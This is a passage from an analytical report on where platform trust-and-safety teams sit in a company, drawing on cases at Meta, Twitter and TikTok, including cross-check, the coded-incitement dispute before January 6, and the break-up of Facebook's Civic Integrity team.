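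4. In difficult cases, that team consults content policy experts and the local public policy, communications and legal teams.
5. The most sensitive cases go to Meta's global leadership.

If a reviewer at any stage finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up. Meta therefore removes a listed user's post only after at least three reviews have found a violation. Public policy staff join at the fourth stage, where the cases are few and politically sensitive.

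Meta had a reasonable motive for checking its enforcement decisions. It made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. When reviewers rechecked listed users' posts, they reversed between 30% and 90% of the initial findings, depending on the period. Many of the posts that cross-check protected were therefore within the rules, and mistakenly removing a journalist's report from a war zone does real harm.

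But journalists were not the main group on the lists. Meta had a team that made sure eligible government officials were enrolled, and it set spending or revenue criteria for businesses, but it had no comprehensive system for finding journalists and human rights defenders. It also ranked accounts partly by the seniority of the executive who would get involved if it made a mistake, and it gave the highest rating to cases likely to reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. Meta told the Oversight Board that it generally preferred leaving up posts that broke its rules to removing acceptable ones, because of "the perception of censorship".

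The extra reviews were slow. A decision took more than five days on average, and one post waited 222 days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views soon after they are published. In the best-known case, the Brazilian soccer player Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the video reached 56 million views before Meta removed it. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog. It also disclosed that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty would have been to disable the account.

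None of these figures shows how often public policy staff changed a decision. Meta could have looked for signs of their influence by comparing the accuracy of cross-check decisions with that of ordinary ones, but it gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it had.

### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

One of the Board's 32 recommendations directly addressed reporting lines. It asked Meta to keep business considerations out of the review of posts that matter for human rights, and to ensure that the team in charge does not report to public policy, government relations or anyone who manages relationships with the affected users. Another asked for specialized teams, independent of political and economic influence, to decide who goes on the lists.

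Facebook created the Oversight Board to hear appeals about users' posts and to recommend changes in policy, as the legal scholar Kate Klonick explains in a study of its origins. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it has committed only to answering the recommendations publicly. The Board also depends on Meta for information. It asked 74 questions about cross-check and got full answers to 58. Meta refused to hand over the list of protected accounts, citing privacy, and took almost five months to provide limited data about them instead.

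Meta marked both recommendations "Implementing in Part". On the first, it promised to keep refining its "guardrails" against bias but did not promise to change any reporting lines. It said that public policy was only one of many teams consulted and that no single team's views determined the outcome.

On the second, Meta pointed to an existing separation. The Global Operations department, which has a different reporting line from public policy, ran the lists and judged eligibility for three of the six categories. The legal and partnerships teams judged the other three. This kept lobbyists from choosing who got protection, but a partnerships team has commercial relationships to look after, so it is still subject to economic influence. Meta added that all its teams "ultimately ladder up to the same leadership".

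Meta agreed to other changes, including clearing the backlog, separating human rights cases from business ones where possible, and reviewing most list entries every year. Its published response, updated in October 2024, records a new name for the list-based program but no new reporting line for the people who make the decisions. These changes could shorten the time that harmful posts stay up, but they leave public policy staff involved in the hardest cases.

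### Douek's wall and Klonick's reply

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that the usual remedy for bad moderation, giving each user a better appeal, comes too late and fixes too little. She would regulate how companies organize moderation before anyone posts anything. One of her proposals is a "separation of functions", borrowed from government agencies. As Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) describes it, the people who enforce the rules would report through a different chain from those whose performance depends on product growth or political lobbying.

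Douek explained the reasoning in an interview on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022). If a lobbyist interferes with a decision, an appeal might correct it, but only if someone appeals. She cited Oversight Board figures showing that people appealed the removal of their own posts 20 times as often as they asked for someone else's post to come down. This is a particular problem for political exemptions, since the politician whose post stays up has no reason to complain. A wall would stop the interference earlier and protect decisions that nobody appeals. Douek noted that banks and government agencies already use such walls to keep people with different incentives out of enforcement decisions.

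Ari Waldman, reviewing a draft for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, agreed that moderation staff need to be separate from departments with conflicting motives. He also warned that companies can comply with this kind of regulation for show, producing plans and audits that change little.

Klonick's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) is much more critical. Most of her reply disputes Douek's account of earlier scholarship, which Klonick says had long treated moderation as a complex system. She finds nearly all of Douek's reforms modest and familiar, and objects mainly to having a government agency enforce them. An agency with power over the "quality" of moderation, a standard Douek leaves open, could control speech through the parts of the system that are hardest for the public to see. Klonick also cites Ethan Bernstein's research in factories, which found that closer observation can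 lead workers to hide what they do. Requiring more reports from platforms might likewise make the reports look better without improving moderation.

These objections are weaker against the wall itself, which a company can build without a regulator, as Twitter did. But a voluntary wall lasts only as long as the chief executive wants it. A regulator could make it permanent, but the government would then have a say in how companies organize decisions about speech, including speech about the government. Klonick is right that this is a serious drawback. A law limited to reporting lines would intrude less than one that covered the quality of decisions, because an official could check who reports to whom without reading any posts.

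Any separation between public policy staff and safety reviewers would also have to let information through. Meta's Early Response Team lacked language and regional expertise and relied on others for context, and public policy staff often have such knowledge. Policy staff could share it with the reviewers in writing but have no vote, and the written input would also leave a record of any political argument they made.

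### Kaplan's promotion and the rules of January 2025

Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025. On January 2, it announced that Kaplan would succeed Clegg as head of global affairs. On January 7, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Kaplan published "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", which set out a new approach to content. Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States, replace it with a system like Twitter's Community Notes, and lift restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. Its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and Meta would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. It would also move the teams that write the rules and review content from California to Texas and other places.

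Kaplan's main argument was about mistakes. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. If the count is right, that is a substantial benefit, because each mistake silences someone who followed the rules. But Meta was also removing much less content, and a company that makes half as many removals with the same accuracy will make half as many mistakes. To show that its judgment had improved, Meta would need to publish the share of removals that were wrong before and after the change.

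Some harmful content became more common on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first increase to a spike in violating posts in March and the second partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Both increases are small in absolute terms, but users saw roughly 40% more violent and graphic content. These prevalence figures include only content that the current rules forbid, so they can't measure the effect of allowing posts that used to count as hate speech.

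The executive responsible for relations with governments announced rules that the incoming government was likely to welcome, but the reporting line alone may not explain the changes. Zuckerberg presented them himself in a video, and had already overruled his experts in favor of looser rules in the Jones case. A separate head of content policy might have objected, or insisted on studying the effects first, but would still have worked for him. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which had no power to reverse the changes, criticized Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure, and asked it to assess their effects on human rights.

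## Safety under the general counsel

A general counsel usually has no launch date or growth target to meet, so a safety team that reports to one faces less pressure from product managers. But lawyers attend first to what the law requires and what could get the company sued, and they influence which documents the company keeps and who may read them.

The general counsel's control over documents rests largely on attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep communications with its lawyers confidential when it seeks legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee who writes a privileged memo generally can't decide to disclose it. A safety finding in such a memo may reach the chief executive quickly but never reach a regulator, a court or the next head of safety.

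### Where trust and safety sat at Twitter

Vijaya Gadde became Twitter's general counsel in 2013 and was its chief legal officer from 2018 to October 2022. In *Written Statement of Vijaya Gadde* (2023), she told Congress that trust and safety, public policy, corporate security and compliance had all reported to her. She did not say when each team did, but other testimony suggests that trust and safety was under her by the winter of 2020–21. Anika Collier Navaroli, then the most senior expert on Twitter's US safety policy team, testified in the House January 6th Committee's *Deposition of J. Smith* (2022), which concealed her name. She said that her team and Site Integrity both answered to Del Harvey, the vice president of trust and safety, and that the most sensitive decisions went from Harvey to Gadde and the chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Zatko, who ran security, also placed Site Integrity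 "in Counsel" rather than in his own department.

Gadde was only partly separated from business goals. She told Congress that she was responsible for helping to meet the corporate goals Dorsey set, and that he had made healthier conversation a priority partly because revenue and user growth were falling. The Facebook employee who praised Twitter for keeping content policy and public policy in separate reporting chains was only partly right, because Gadde also supervised the lobbyists and so headed both chains.

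A 2020 dispute over a tweet by Senator Tom Cotton involved all of these teams. Navaroli's team concluded that the tweet broke the rules. Public policy staff contacted his office and explored whether he could delete it and post an acceptable version. Twitter's lawyers stepped in, and the deliberations lasted most of the day. Leadership then decided to do nothing because the damage was done by then. Navaroli couldn't tell the committee what the lawyers had advised because her own attorney stopped her.

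### Reading the rules like statutes

Yoel Roth, who led Site Integrity and later all of trust and safety at Twitter, thought that lawyers had also shaped how platforms interpret their rules. In *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (2023), he recalls staff agonizing over whether a decision matched earlier ones. One internal guideline required several mild insults before the company would act. When the model Chrissy Teigen aimed a crude three-word phrase at President Trump in 2019, Roth analyzed its grammar to decide whether it contained three insults or one. He decided it was one, which was part of the reason the tweet stayed up.

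The same habits had more serious results in August 2022. An account called Libs of TikTok falsely accused hospitals that treated transgender children of abusing them, and the hospitals received bomb threats. Twitter's rule on hateful conduct protected transgender people but not doctors. Roth's team recommended banning the account, arguing that an attack on the doctors amounted to an attack on their patients. Executives overruled the team because they wanted to judge only what was "within the four walls of the tweet" and feared that a looser reading would be extended to other borderline posts.

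Applying rules literally can also keep a mistaken penalty in place. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to New York Post articles about Hunter Biden's laptop, citing its policy on hacked materials. It changed the policy within 24 hours and admitted its mistake. But Twitter's practice was not to apply new policies to old posts, so it told the newspaper to delete its original tweets to get its account back, even though it could then post the same articles again. The Post refused, and Twitter took two weeks to make an exception. Gadde told Congress that, in hindsight, Twitter should have reinstated the account immediately.

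Twitter's guidance mattered less when the user was powerful enough. The company's internal guidance listed "go back to where you came from" as an example of abuse against immigrants. When Trump used similar words about four congresswomen in 2019, Navaroli's team recommended a warning label. Harvey called the recommendation shocking and cleared the tweets in her own written assessment. Twitter then removed the phrase from its policy, according to Navaroli's testimony as reported by Michigan Public (2023).

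### The policy on coded incitement

At a presidential debate in September 2020, Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by". That fall, Twitter's lawyers asked for a policy on similar language in tweets. By early November, Navaroli's team had drafted one on "coded incitement to violence". Under the draft, her team would judge each tweet in context, and Twitter would remove violating tweets without further penalizing users, since they couldn't know about an unpublished rule.

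The team also tested the draft on more than 500 tweets that a bot had collected, which contained phrases such as "locked and loaded" and "civil war". Staff who normally reviewed perhaps five tweets a day read them and judged the vast majority to be violations. Navaroli took the results to Harvey and warned that people were going to start shooting each other.

Harvey refused to approve the policy or remove the tweets. According to Navaroli, Harvey objected that someone might be "locked and loaded" at home in self-defense. Navaroli's 2024 CJR article, *The Second Insurrection That Wasn't*, reports a later explanation, that Harvey wanted to avoid removing innocent posts, such as one from someone drinking before a concert. That is a reasonable worry about any list of banned phrases, especially a secret one. But the team had read the tweets in context to address this problem and routinely wrote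 exceptions into its guidance. Navaroli testified that Harvey offered no data to support the objection.

Twitter instead issued narrower guidance on post-election protests. It covered "locked and loaded" but left out other phrases on the team's list, such as "1776" and "revolution". When Navaroli kept asking what to do about the rest, her manager replied that Twitter had no policy on coded incitement.

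In *Written Testimony of Anika Collier Navaroli*, Navaroli (2023) told Congress that on January 5, 2021, a colleague asked managers whether someone would have to get shot before the team could take down tweets. The next morning, she warned Twitter's lawyers that leadership had hamstrung her team. She had come to see the inaction as a legal liability and did not want her colleagues to take the blame. After the attack on the Capitol began, she adapted the unused policy. The legal department reviewed it, and moderators around the world received it in less than two hours.

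The lawyers in this account asked for the policy and helped approve it in the emergency. The head of trust and safety blocked it, so the case is poor evidence that lawyers suppress safety work. It better supports the view that a general counsel's backing does little if safety findings don't get past the executive one level below. Navaroli did not know exactly what her manager had told Harvey, and her testimony doesn't establish whether Harvey took the dispute to Gadde. She believes that enforcement from November onward might have changed the events of January 6, but nobody can test that.

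Twitter's lawyers also influenced what investigators learned. They gave the committee a timeline stating that safety staff had updated the coded-incitement guidance on November 4 to permit action on more tweets. Navaroli testified that this was inaccurate, because Harvey had told her not to remove anything under the guidance. The committee already had the draft policy, but could not tell from the draft alone that Twitter had never put it into effect.

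### Banning Donald Trump

Harvey could decide most cases involving heads of state, but a decision about Trump's account needed both Gadde and Dorsey. Navaroli's team could not open the account in its internal moderation tool.

On January 8, after a temporary suspension ended, Trump tweeted that his supporters would not be "disrespected" and that he would not attend the inauguration. Navaroli's team first found no violation, then wrote a second assessment under the rule against glorifying violence and recommended a permanent ban. Navaroli said her team often reached a different answer after talking to lawyers. Harvey was skeptical and asked for evidence that users were planning another attack, which the team found in replies about January 17. The head of legal added material, and the document went to Gadde and Dorsey.

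That same day, Gadde had told employees that Trump had not broken enough of the rules on glorifying violence to merit a permanent ban, according to The Washington Post's *Twitter lawyer long weighed safety, free speech. Then Musk called her out* (2022). By evening, Twitter had banned him under those rules. New evidence about January 17 could justify the reversal, but the reversal also shows how much discretion remained in a system meant to treat similar cases the same way.

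Navaroli's team had marked its recommendation as privileged. According to Navaroli, Harvey pasted the text into a new file so that the authors' names and edits would not appear. But Dorsey insisted on publishing the reasons for a ban, and Roth says the resulting blog post was a lightly edited version of the internal document. So the public could read much of what Navaroli's attorney would not let her describe in detail to Congress the following year.

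James Baker, Twitter's former deputy general counsel, described similar limits in the House Oversight Committee's *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023), saying that his duties to a former client and his nondisclosure agreements constrained his testimony. Privilege can encourage employees to speak candidly with lawyers about problems, but here it also made it harder to learn from what happened. Navaroli repeatedly asked for a review of the decisions of January 6 to 8. She believed outside counsel was conducting some kind of retrospective, but said the review she had asked for never took place.

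### TikTok moves safety to operations

In February 2024, TikTok moved its trust and safety team from Erich Andersen, general counsel of its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to Adam Presser, TikTok's head of operations. Sam Gutelle of Tubefilter, citing The Information, adds that Cormac Keenan, the Dublin-based head of trust and safety, would become an adviser.

The move brought safety closer to a department that was trying to win partnerships with creators, brands and publishers. It also shifted control from ByteDance to TikTok, because Presser reported to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew. Gutelle saw a political advantage in putting an American in charge while US officials were questioning TikTok's ties to China. TikTok therefore had reasons for the change that had little to do with whether lawyers or operations managers run safety better.

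TikTok's enforcement reports show no sudden change. The company removed about 176 million videos in the last quarter of 2023 and about 179 million in the second quarter of 2024, roughly 1% of uploads in both periods. Automated systems' share of removals rose from about 73% to about 81%. These figures measure activity rather than safety. Removals can hold steady while users see more harmful videos, if more of those videos escape detection or stay up longer. The reorganization alone also can't explain the growth of automation, because TikTok was investing in it anyway.

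Automation became the main argument for job cuts the following year. In August 2025 TikTok announced that hundreds of trust and safety jobs in London were at risk, Sky News reported. Sky News understood that agency workers in other countries would replace some of the moderators. The Trades Union Congress (TUC, 2025) wrote to members of Parliament that TikTok would cut more than 400 jobs and effectively end content moderation in London. The TUC had an interest in protecting those jobs, but it pointed out that TikTok had advertised its "deep commitment to safety" when it announced in June that it would create hundreds of British jobs.

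Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked TikTok what the threatened jobs contributed to moderation and whether the company had assessed the risks to users. LBC reported the committee's complaint that relying more on AI "directly contradicts" TikTok's earlier emphasis on human moderators. TikTok argued that it could scale up moderation by using more AI and concentrating the work in fewer places. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation amid proposed job cuts* (2025) reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the company had "come up empty" when asked to show that the change would not put users at greater risk. TikTok's failure to provide evidence of safety is not evidence that the change would harm users.

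In the United States, authority over safety moved again in January 2026, when TikTok completed a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors to avoid a ban. The venture has the final say over trust and safety policies and content moderation for American users. Its chief executive is Presser, who had taken over safety from ByteDance's lawyer. Safety staff there therefore have a direct line to the chief executive, but Presser must also answer for growth.

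### Meta's lawyers and research on children

At Meta, the dispute was over whether researchers could create findings at all. In September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former researchers on Meta's virtual reality products, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted, altered or suppressed research on harm to children. Sattizahn said his team had learned in interviews in Germany that adults had made sexual demands of children in virtual reality. He testified that Meta then told the researchers to erase the evidence.

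Meta called the allegations nonsense and said the former employees had selected documents to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It argued that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

Lawyers can approve a study and still remove its most important question, so the number of approved studies does not disprove the complaint. Meta's privacy argument is stronger, since a company shouldn't keep a child's identifiable testimony just because it is useful. But researchers could usually delete the recording and keep an anonymous note that the abuse had occurred, so what matters most is whether Meta let them. A list of the studies its lawyers rejected or changed, with their reasons, would help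 settle the dispute.

The law gives lawyers a reason to be cautious. Some duties under the main US law on children's online privacy depend on whether a company actually knows that a user is under 13. If research reveals many such users, it can create legal obligations and provide evidence for lawsuits. A lawyer who advises against asking users' ages may be giving the company sound legal advice while leaving its safety staff unable to measure how many users are under 13.

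### Whether compliance is replacing safety

Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance work, which would put lawyers at the center of the field. *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (Jackson, 2025) quotes a draft in which they contrast people who ask how to make a platform safer with people who ask how to comply with the law. They concede that the answers may be the same, but write that the second question "lends itself to creative lawyering and avoidance."

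The best evidence for this comes from Europe's Digital Services Act. Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, explains that platforms must report each moderation decision to an EU database, which had more than nine billion entries by October 2024. A reader can look up how often a platform removed posts as a "risk for public security", but not what the posts said. The largest platforms also undergo annual audits. One auditor told Keller that he would ask what process and data a company had used to set a rule, not whether the rule was right. A moderator at a smaller platform complained of spending too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe."

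Keller, a former Google lawyer, also sees a benefit in standard records, because without them outsiders can't check whether a platform treats users consistently. Navaroli's experience supports that point. No law required Twitter to adopt her policy, but a duty to assess the risk and record the reasons for its decision might have forced an earlier answer, or at least left a clearer account of who had said no.

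Compliance has long been part of trust and safety work. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* notes that companies set up many of the teams partly to comply with laws on copyright and illegal content that date from around 2000. Twitter was already analyzing insults in a legalistic way before the DSA existed. TikTok moved safety out of the legal department after the DSA took effect, which shows that the shift Citron and Waldman describe need not put a lawyer in charge. The move does not refute them, because a company's legal duties can expand wherever its safety team sits.

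The allegations against Meta fit their thesis less well. Compliance work creates records for regulators, while the former researchers accused Meta's lawyers of preventing or destroying records. A general counsel may have to both document risks where the law demands it and limit documents that could help someone sue. Jackson, who investigated social media for the January 6th Committee, doubts that a culture of compliance caused the recent increase in abuse and instead blames companies' apparent lack of concern about the consequences.

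Legal duties may protect safety budgets, as defenders of the turn toward compliance argue, but a law can require a risk review or a moderation system without guaranteeing anyone's job. Executives began treating safety teams as cost centers during the layoffs that followed 2022, according to Tech Policy Press, and work that the law requires is harder to cut. Even so, Meta cut more than 100 risk jobs while still under its FTC order, and TikTok announced its London cuts after Britain's Online Safety Act had come into force. Both companies said AI could do much of the work, and if it performs as well as they say, users may lose nothing.

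Regulators could test that claim by asking for error rates and prevalence before and after the cuts. Keller fears they will instead measure how quickly platforms resolve complaints, because speed is easy to count, and that moderators will then favor the decisions that take the fewest clicks. Citron and Waldman also propose a union that could bargain for the staff's job security. Jackson finds this one of their most exciting ideas, but doubts workers could achieve it while the US labor board is so weak.

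## Breaking up a central safety team

Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on the platform's role in elections around the world and in politically fragile countries such as Myanmar. Samidh Chakrabarti led the team of about 300 people. On December 2, 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook told employees in memos that it was breaking the team up. The Information reported that the team's members would join teams in a larger organization, Central Integrity, under Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity. Chakrabarti was taking a leave of absence and would likely look for a new role when he returned.

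Five weeks later, rioters stormed the US Capitol, and some of them had organized on Facebook. Whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Civic Integrity, links the team's breakup to the riot. Facebook denies the link and says it never disbanded the team.

### What Civic Integrity could do

Unlike Twitter's Site Integrity team, Civic Integrity had its own engineers. Haugen described their work in the January 6th Select Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021). Some wrote the software for Facebook's crisis centers, which brought together staff from across the company during elections. Others built shared tools, such as a system for finding accounts that acted together. The team reviewed its own launches and projects every week, and Chakrabarti decided when to open a crisis center. Members also agreed to an informal "civic oath" to put the public's interest ahead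 of Facebook's, according to a TIME article reposted on the blog American Power (2021).

The team still didn't always get its way. In August 2020 Haugen attended a review of a weakness in Facebook's groups. When Facebook removed a group for violence, the group's administrators could open another with the same name and a clean record. People at the meeting decided that aggressive action wasn't feasible because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. Haugen later heard from a reporter that Facebook had done something about the problem, but she didn't know what.

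Haugen had also heard in a meeting that Civic Integrity was funded from the antitrust budget, because people feared that mishandling the election could get Facebook broken up. She told the committee she had no documents to support this. If it was true, the team's funding depended on a threat that would seem less urgent after the election.

### Who was in charge afterwards

"We did not disband Civic Integrity," Rosen told TIME. He said Facebook had integrated the team into a larger one so that its work on elections could help with other subjects, such as health. OpenAI gave a similar answer about its Preparedness staff in 2026. Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president of content policy, explained Facebook's reasoning in a CNN interview that Media Matters (2021) transcribed. She said separate teams working on COVID and the election had each been learning how to label posts and build information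 pages, and Facebook wanted them to learn together. She added that more people now worked on these issues.

The staff still worked in a safety organization under one vice president, so this was not a switch to the dispersed model. But elections no longer had a separate team with its own head. Haugen believed Rosen had come from Facebook's growth team, though she told the committee to check. She didn't name his manager, but if he reported to an executive responsible for growth, a warning about elections would have had to pass through someone with a reason to play it down.

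The committee asked Haugen who should have pulled staff off other projects to prepare for January 6. She wasn't sure but guessed Rosen. She also didn't know who could open a crisis center once Chakrabarti was no longer in charge. A planning document dated December 11 set aside the week of January 4 for performance reviews, which can take an employee a week or two and senior managers longer. Another document in her files described an increase in posts calling for civil war in the United States and Ethiopia, and included a proposal to develop a policy on them. Staff could still spot a risk after the merger, but Haugen couldn't say who had the authority to make responding to it a priority.

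Haugen was not an executive, and someone may have had that authority without her knowing. In the January 6th Select Committee's *Interview of Brian Fishman* (2022), Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on terrorist and hate groups, described more preparation. He named Molly Cutler, who led one of Facebook's strategic response teams, as a key driver of the crisis center. Around New Year, his team saw threats on other sites, including TheDonald.win and Parler, become more specific about the Capitol. The crisis center was due to be on high alert for Georgia's runoff elections on January 5. Fishman's team asked it to stay on high alert the next day, and it kept extra people on call.

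Haugen told PBS that "no one was awake at the wheel over the holidays" to restore the election safeguards. Fishman's account shows that people were watching by early January, but it doesn't show that anyone considered restoring the safeguards in late December. A note from the crisis center included a joke about its "unexpected 3 weeks" on alert. Haugen took this to mean that Facebook had started at the last moment. It could also mean that the staff expected to stand down after Georgia voted and had to stay because of the riot.

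### Which safeguards Facebook removed

Before the election, Facebook had prepared temporary "break the glass" measures for times when harmful posts might spread faster than its usual systems could handle. For example, it could limit the reach of live videos about the election or automatically remove suspicious posts with less certainty than it normally required. Leaked documents indicate that Facebook had dismantled many of its election safeguards by mid-December, according to *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021). Facebook also ended a News Feed change that had favored authoritative news outlets over hyperpartisan ones. Some employees had asked to keep that change, according to a New York Times report quoted in *What's worse than an insurrection?* (2022), a collection of press reports by the campaign group Accountable Tech.

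Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, wrote that Facebook left many other temporary safeguards in place until the inauguration. It also paused political ads from Election Day until then and kept its elections center open. After the riot, Facebook canceled plans to resume recommending civic groups to users, according to a Wall Street Journal article included in a congressional hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2023).

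The leaked documents and Rosen's statement don't necessarily conflict, since Facebook could have removed many measures and kept many others. Haugen suggested a subpoena and told the committee that an internal database recorded when and where Facebook applied each measure. Those records could show which measures were off on January 6. To connect their removal with the reorganization, investigators would also need to know who made each decision and whether Civic Integrity would have decided differently.

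### Whether the break-up affected January 6

The safeguards might have ended in December anyway, because Facebook had designed them to be temporary. Rosen said the company turned some off as warning signals, such as the number of reported posts, returned to normal. Fishman considered these measurements thoughtful but too narrow, because they mainly covered activity on Facebook while the threats he worried about were appearing elsewhere. Keeping Civic Integrity together would not by itself have broadened the measurements.

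Several other failures began before the break-up. On November 5, Facebook removed the first group of the "Stop the Steal" movement, which falsely claimed that Trump had won. Its replacements included some of the fastest-growing groups in Facebook's history, and an internal document from about a week later still listed groups with the slogan in their names. Civic Integrity existed throughout that period. A 2021 internal review concluded that Facebook had focused on individual violations and missed the harm done by the wider network. It also found that the company had little policy on coordinated harm by people using their real identities.

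A former member of Civic Integrity told TIME that the break-up made it harder to respond to January 6, because many people left and the remaining teams had much less power to change anything. That is plausible, since people who have new managers and have lost their former head will probably respond more slowly in a crisis. But the source spoke anonymously and about their own former team. Some people also left for other reasons. BuzzFeed News reported in December 2020 that employees ashamed of the company's impact had been quitting since May.

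The reorganization probably slowed Facebook's response, but the evidence does not show that an intact Civic Integrity team would have prevented the attack. Fishman testified that the Oath Keepers, one of the groups that worried him most, no longer used Facebook as a primary place to coordinate.

The break-up had a clearer effect on Haugen. In Tech Policy Press's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, she recalled contacting Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on the day Facebook dissolved the team. Much of what the public knows about Facebook's safety work comes from the documents she later leaked.

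### From 300 people to 60

By June 2022, about 60 people at Meta worked primarily on elections, while others split their time with other projects, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* (2022). Accountable Tech describes this reduction as an 80% cut in core election staff, from 300.

That probably overstates the loss. The Times's figure of more than 300 was for an election team drawn from across the company in 2020, so it may not have covered the same people as Civic Integrity. The 60 also leaves out people who worked on elections part-time. If 240 others each spent a quarter of their time on elections, they would add the equivalent of 60 full-time staff, and the cut would be 60% rather than 80%. Meta also needed fewer staff for a midterm election than for a presidential one.

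The Times found another change that is easier to interpret. The staff working on election security had met weekly with Zuckerberg, the chief executive, but by 2022 they met instead with Nick Clegg, who oversaw the company's lobbyists and had political relationships to protect. That August, Chakrabarti complained publicly that Meta's plans for the midterms didn't mention any temporary changes to ranking. He called this a big step backwards and thought ranking mattered much more than any specific moderation rule.

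### The security team and Responsible Innovation

Facebook had already broken up a central team in 2018, when it moved the security specialists under Alex Stamos into product and engineering teams. It did not replace him as chief security officer after he left that year. Fishman reported to both Stamos and Bickert when he was hired, but mainly to Bickert, on the policy side, after Stamos left.

The old arrangement had not worked especially well. The central security team detected Russian activity related to the US election in March 2016, but Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, didn't find out until nine months later, according to a book described in Columbia Journalism Review's *New details on the friction Trump caused inside Facebook*. The work also continued after the central team was broken up. Rosen's account of the 2020 election lists 16 deceptive networks that Facebook removed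 for targeting the United States, five of them Russian. These removals show that a company can break up a central team and keep doing its work, but not that dispersal made investigators more effective, since Facebook was also investing much more in election security by then.

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had a broader job and is harder to judge. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set it up in 2018 to help product teams find and address potential harms to society, Fortune (2022) reported. It had about 20 engineers, ethicists and other specialists. For example, it advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*.

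Meta closed the team in September 2022, while it was cutting costs after its first fall in revenue as a public company. A spokesman said the work was "more of a priority than ever" and Meta was placing dedicated experts in its most important product areas. APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, a repost of a CNET article, also reports his claim that more people were doing this work in product teams than two years earlier. Most of the former members would continue the work elsewhere in Meta, although the company did not guarantee them jobs.

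Meta told the Journal that future work would be more "issue-specific". That approach suits a known problem, such as protecting teenagers' privacy, because a company can hire an expert and set a goal. It suits the race filter less well, because a filter can work as designed and break no rule. Someone has to ask whether the product should have the filter before there is an issue to assign.

### Telling integration from loss

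Fishman explained why dispersal can work. "Everybody at a tech company orbits around the engineers," he told the committee, because engineers get things done. That supports TSPA's point that dispersed staff can shape a product early, whereas a central office may send a warning that nobody acts on. Fishman had also heard that having its own engineers made Civic Integrity less collaborative, since it could build things without asking other teams, and that it annoyed those teams by trying to change recommendation systems without always involving them. He stressed that this was hearsay. Teams that run recommendation systems may also complain about any safety team that tries to change them. But if the complaint was fair, merging the teams was a reasonable response.

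An executive can make the same case for a merger that preserves the work and for one that slowly ends it. The easiest thing for outsiders to check is whether each risk that crosses products still has a named owner who can reassign staff. Facebook could have answered much of Haugen's criticism by announcing on December 2 who would open the next crisis center. The owner also needs time and staff. In April 2021 Facebook moved CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders see which posts were spreading, under its integrity team. *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) reported that CrowdTangle's co-founder, Brandon Silverman, stopped managing the team day to day and that Facebook sent some of his staff to other divisions. By August 2022 the tool had stopped accepting new users and didn't work on some days, according to press reports that Accountable Tech collected.

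Headcount is useful only if the company counts the same work before and after the reorganization, including the hours of people who split their time. Meta's statement that more people worked on responsible innovation than two years earlier would be more informative if Meta had also said how many people did and how much of their time they spent on it. A count a year after the reorganization would be better still, because staff may keep their old duties at first and lose them when a new manager sets new goals.

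Someone also has to combine what the scattered staff know. In December 2020, the people deciding when to end Facebook's safeguards relied mainly on activity on Facebook, while Fishman's team was watching other sites. A regular summary of both, sent to someone who could restore the safeguards, would have given Facebook a better chance of noticing that reports from its own users were falling while threats elsewhere were worsening.

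## Twitter's cuts after 2022 and what enforcement data can show

Facebook could argue that its election staff were still at work after it broke up their team, but Twitter lost most of its employees. Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion on October 27, 2022, and by early January 2023 about 5,000 of its 7,500 employees had left or lost their jobs, according to Wagner (2023), in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*. Musk renamed the platform X that July. Researchers' measurements of hateful speech on the platform since the purchase seem to contradict X's own enforcement figures, and neither set of data shows what difference the new reporting line made.

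### Who ran safety after the purchase

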